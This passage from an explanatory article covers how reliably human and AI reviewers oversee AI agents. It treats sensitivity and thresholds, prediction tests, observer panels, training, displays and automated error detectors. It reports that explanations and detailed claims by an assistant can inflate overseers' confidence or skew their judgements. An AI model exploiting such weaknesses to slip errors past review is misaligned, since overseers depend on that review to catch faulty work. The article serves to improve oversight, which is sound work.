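The measured rates can be used to estimate how reliable a reviewer's approvals are. If 5% of an agent's answers are wrong, about 3.5% of the answers approved by a reviewer with the flowchart's rates will still be wrong, compared with about 1.9% with the checklist's rates. Rejections are also less reliable than they seem, since with the flowchart's rates only about 15% of the rejected answers would be wrong.

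The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the share of wrong runs, the threshold that keeps the expected cost lowest is

c = ln[(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm / (p × cost of a missed error)] / d′.

When half the runs are wrong and both mistakes are equally bad, c should be 0. Suppose instead that one run in 20 is wrong and a missed error is five times as bad as a false alarm. The best c for a reviewer with a d′ of 0.93 is then about 1.4, at which they would catch only 17% of errors. This reviewer needs better evidence, because urging them to be more careful would mostly make them reject more good work.

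Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a case in which accuracy alone would have been misleading. Five language models, rather than people, served as overseers and judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations alongside customer reviews that always revealed any error. The researchers varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked, and as the claims became more detailed, the overseers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They still caught almost every error, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%, and c fell from −0.94 to about −1.6.

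So the overseers had become more suspicious, with no sign that they had become less able. It is hard to say more about their ability, because d′ depends heavily on the correction when almost nobody misses anything. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, the detailed claims increased the total harm from the overseers' mistakes by about 50%. The claims would be worth having only if a missed error were more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

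*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people using two different AI aids can perform equally well overall but apply different thresholds, and so make different kinds of mistakes.

A low d′ doesn't show what caused it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates the question of whether a sign of trouble is available to the overseer in time from the question of whether the overseer notices it. Showing observers the missed runs again with the relevant step marked would help to tell the two problems apart. If they still see nothing wrong, the fault is probably in the record or in their knowledge of the subject, which closer attention will not fix.

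### Asking observers to predict the agent

Sometimes nobody can say whether a run is right, or the observer's job is to understand the agent rather than grade its work. Researchers can then ask observers to predict what the agent will do and check the predictions against what it does. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict what a model will do with a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see what it did with one input and predict what it will do when the input changes.

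To test whether an explanation helps, researchers ask observers for the same prediction twice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes this method for a model that answers questions. The observer sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed question. The observer then predicts again with the model's explanation added. The difference in accuracy between the two predictions is the effect of the explanation.

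In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test with 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. Accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation and 63.4% with one, a difference of 14 questions in 700 that could well be chance. But the explanations made people much more confident in their predictions, raising average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

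People did best when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question, and worst when the new question reversed an assumption, for instance by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. They answered only 36% of such questions correctly without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from guessing. A plausible detail could also lead someone to abandon a correct guess.

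For game-playing agents, the outcome can depend on the kind of explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue one of four goals in Ms. Pac-Man: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people tried to identify the goal from four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

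| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Picture highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Most of the second row's advantage over guessing comes from one goal. Only the agent that was trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. With the highlighted pictures, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. People seem to have assumed that the agent noticed the same things they would, and for the same reasons.

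People's ratings of how well they understood the explanations would not have revealed any of this. The ratings were unrelated to accuracy, and with descriptions of the next action, more confident answers were more often wrong. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for measuring what people can do with an explanation, partly because so many studies rely on such ratings.

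Explanations can improve people's predictions of what an agent will do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, copied an agent's behaviour into a decision tree, which is a set of if-then rules. A language model then explained each action using only the rules that led to it. Participants predicted the agent's next action more accurately with these explanations, and found them about as helpful as an expert's. But participants were poor at spotting invented facts in explanations, so whoever supplies an explanation has to check it first.

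Researchers can save time by having language models make the predictions, but the results may not apply to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* points out that these models can predict the answer without using the explanation. In Hong and Roth's study, a model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Language models can still expose a bad explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made specific but often wrong claims about what would change the answer.

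The value of a prediction test depends on the situations it includes. If a robot always goes right to reach its charging point, observers can predict its moves without understanding its goal, until someone moves the charging point. Observers should therefore have to predict better than a simple rule, such as "it will do the same again". Chance in the agent's behaviour also limits how accurate their predictions can be. If an agent randomly picks its most common action 70% of the time, nobody can predict its actions correctly more than 70% of the time in the long run.

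For such an agent, it is better to ask observers for a probability of success and compare it with repeated runs. One common score is the average of (p − x)² over the runs, where p is the observer's probability and x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If the agent succeeds on five runs out of ten, an observer who said 90% scores 0.41 and one who said 50% scores 0.25.

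### More observers, and judging before looking

The obvious remedy for an unreliable observer is to add more of them. If n equally good observers rate how suspicious a run looks and someone averages the ratings, sensitivity becomes

d′ × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Five observers with a d′ of 0.93 reach 2.08 if their errors are independent but only 1.20 if ρ is 0.5. In that case, even an unlimited number of observers would not get past about 1.3. As with preference comparisons, averaging removes noise but not a shared bias, such as trust in a tidy-looking process.

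The rule for combining verdicts also matters. If three independent reviewers each had the flowchart's rates, and any one of them could reject a run, they would catch 78% of errors instead of 40%, but they would also reject 31% of good runs instead of 12%. Review would take three times as many working hours, and more good work would be redone.

Different kinds of observer are likely to make different mistakes, so a person and an AI system may make a better pair than two similar people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining their independent judgements can be more accurate than having the AI system advise the person. Advice can work as well if the person is good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect, but people's ability to do this is in doubt.

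To judge independently, people also have to commit to an answer before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Doing the whole task first would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but a reviewer can do a small part of it. For example, they could work out that a charge of 40 with a refund of 40 should leave nothing to pay before opening the program. This fails when the reviewer makes the same assumption as the agent. Someone who never thinks about residents' discounts will commit to the same wrong aquarium price as the agent.

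### Requirements, training and better displays

The checklist gives some support for stating the requirements first, since it had the highest sensitivity in the worked example. It was also the slowest display, at nearly nine minutes per answer, against about six and a half for each of the others. The researchers wrote the requirements themselves, so the result doesn't show that reviewers would think of the right ones. When they built the checklist into a fuller display, accuracy hardly changed, and people became more confident when they missed errors. One participant predicted that with so many requirements they would check a few and be happy with the rest. A safer design might leave each box empty until the reviewer has found the evidence.

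Training with feedback looks promising but is unproven. The programmers who saw how their earlier work had turned out resolved more silent defects afterwards, though practice may explain part of that. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the benefits of training overseers, and of showing them confidence scores, have been inconsistent. Training takes reviewers' time and uses up test runs, since trainers can't reuse a planted error on someone who has seen the answer. Reviewers may also learn to find only the kinds of error that trainers plant, or respond to poor results by rejecting more of everything. To tell whether reviewers have improved, trainers should measure both d′ and c on new kinds of error.

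Interactive traces have the best result of any display. People were more accurate and more than twice as fast with the branching tree built by Yan and colleagues than with a plain log. But there were only ten questions, each about one short extract, and people knew from each question what to look for. The tree marks failed actions in red, so a silent defect, which involves no failed action, would look like any other step. A reviewer who trusts the colours could approve it more quickly than before. Someone also has to build the display and keep it working as the agent's software changes.

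### Help from other programs

An automated detector can read every run, which no team of people can do. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model on the errors they had planted, and it detected about 82% of faulty runs. It identified the exact faulty step and gave a roughly matching description only 54% of the time, and 38% on a type of task missing from its training. Small models without this training scored less than 10%. Liu and colleagues did not test larger current models, which may do much better.

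Building the detector took more than 60,000 labelled runs. Once it is built, its main drawback is false alarms. In a test where half the runs were faulty, the published figures suggest that it flagged about 17% of the sound ones. If only one run in 20 were faulty, about four out of five of its warnings would be false. It may also be worse at finding real errors than planted ones, which another language model helped to write.

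Reviewers can use a detector like this to choose which runs to look at first. Using it to exclude runs from review is riskier, because reviewers would then never learn what it misses. They could check for misses by reviewing a random sample of the runs it did not flag.

AI assistance goes further and gives the reviewer an opinion. The overseers in Chen and colleagues' study caught at least 99% of errors on average when the evidence was in front of them. Their weakness was rejecting good work, but labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. Two models from Anthropic were much steadier than the other three as the assistant's claims grew longer. The errors were easy to detect, so the study doesn't show how well such overseers find hidden ones.

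Every false alarm from an assistant takes up time the assistant was supposed to save, and its confidence may not help people tell good warnings from bad. One overseer's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate assistant can be more useful if its confidence better reflects when it is right. To keep reviewers from losing their skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating them and making sure they keep practicing the underlying work, though both measures reduce the time saved.

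### What to record

"Human reviewers approved the agent's work" is weak evidence unless readers can tell how good the reviewers were. A useful record includes:

- the exact question and the answers people could choose from, including whether they could say that they didn't know
- what they saw, such as the full log, a summary or selected clips, and who chose it
- how many runs, tasks and observers there were, and how many runs each person judged
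- who the observers were, what they knew about the agent and whether they judged independently
- which version of the agent produced the runs
- how someone established the correct answers, and what share of the runs were wrong
- the number of wrong runs flagged and right runs flagged, for each kind of error
- average confidence when people were right and when they were wrong
- the time they took, and any help they had from other programs.

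The raw counts matter most, because readers can use them to calculate d′, c and accuracy and to decide for themselves how to weigh each kind of error. The main entries for the flowchart would fit in a few lines. Twelve employees of one technology company made 35 judgements of three finished runs by an agent based on GPT-4o. Eight of them had used the agent in an earlier study. The group flagged 9 of 23 wrong answers and 1 of 12 right ones. "Insufficient information" counted as correct for some tasks.
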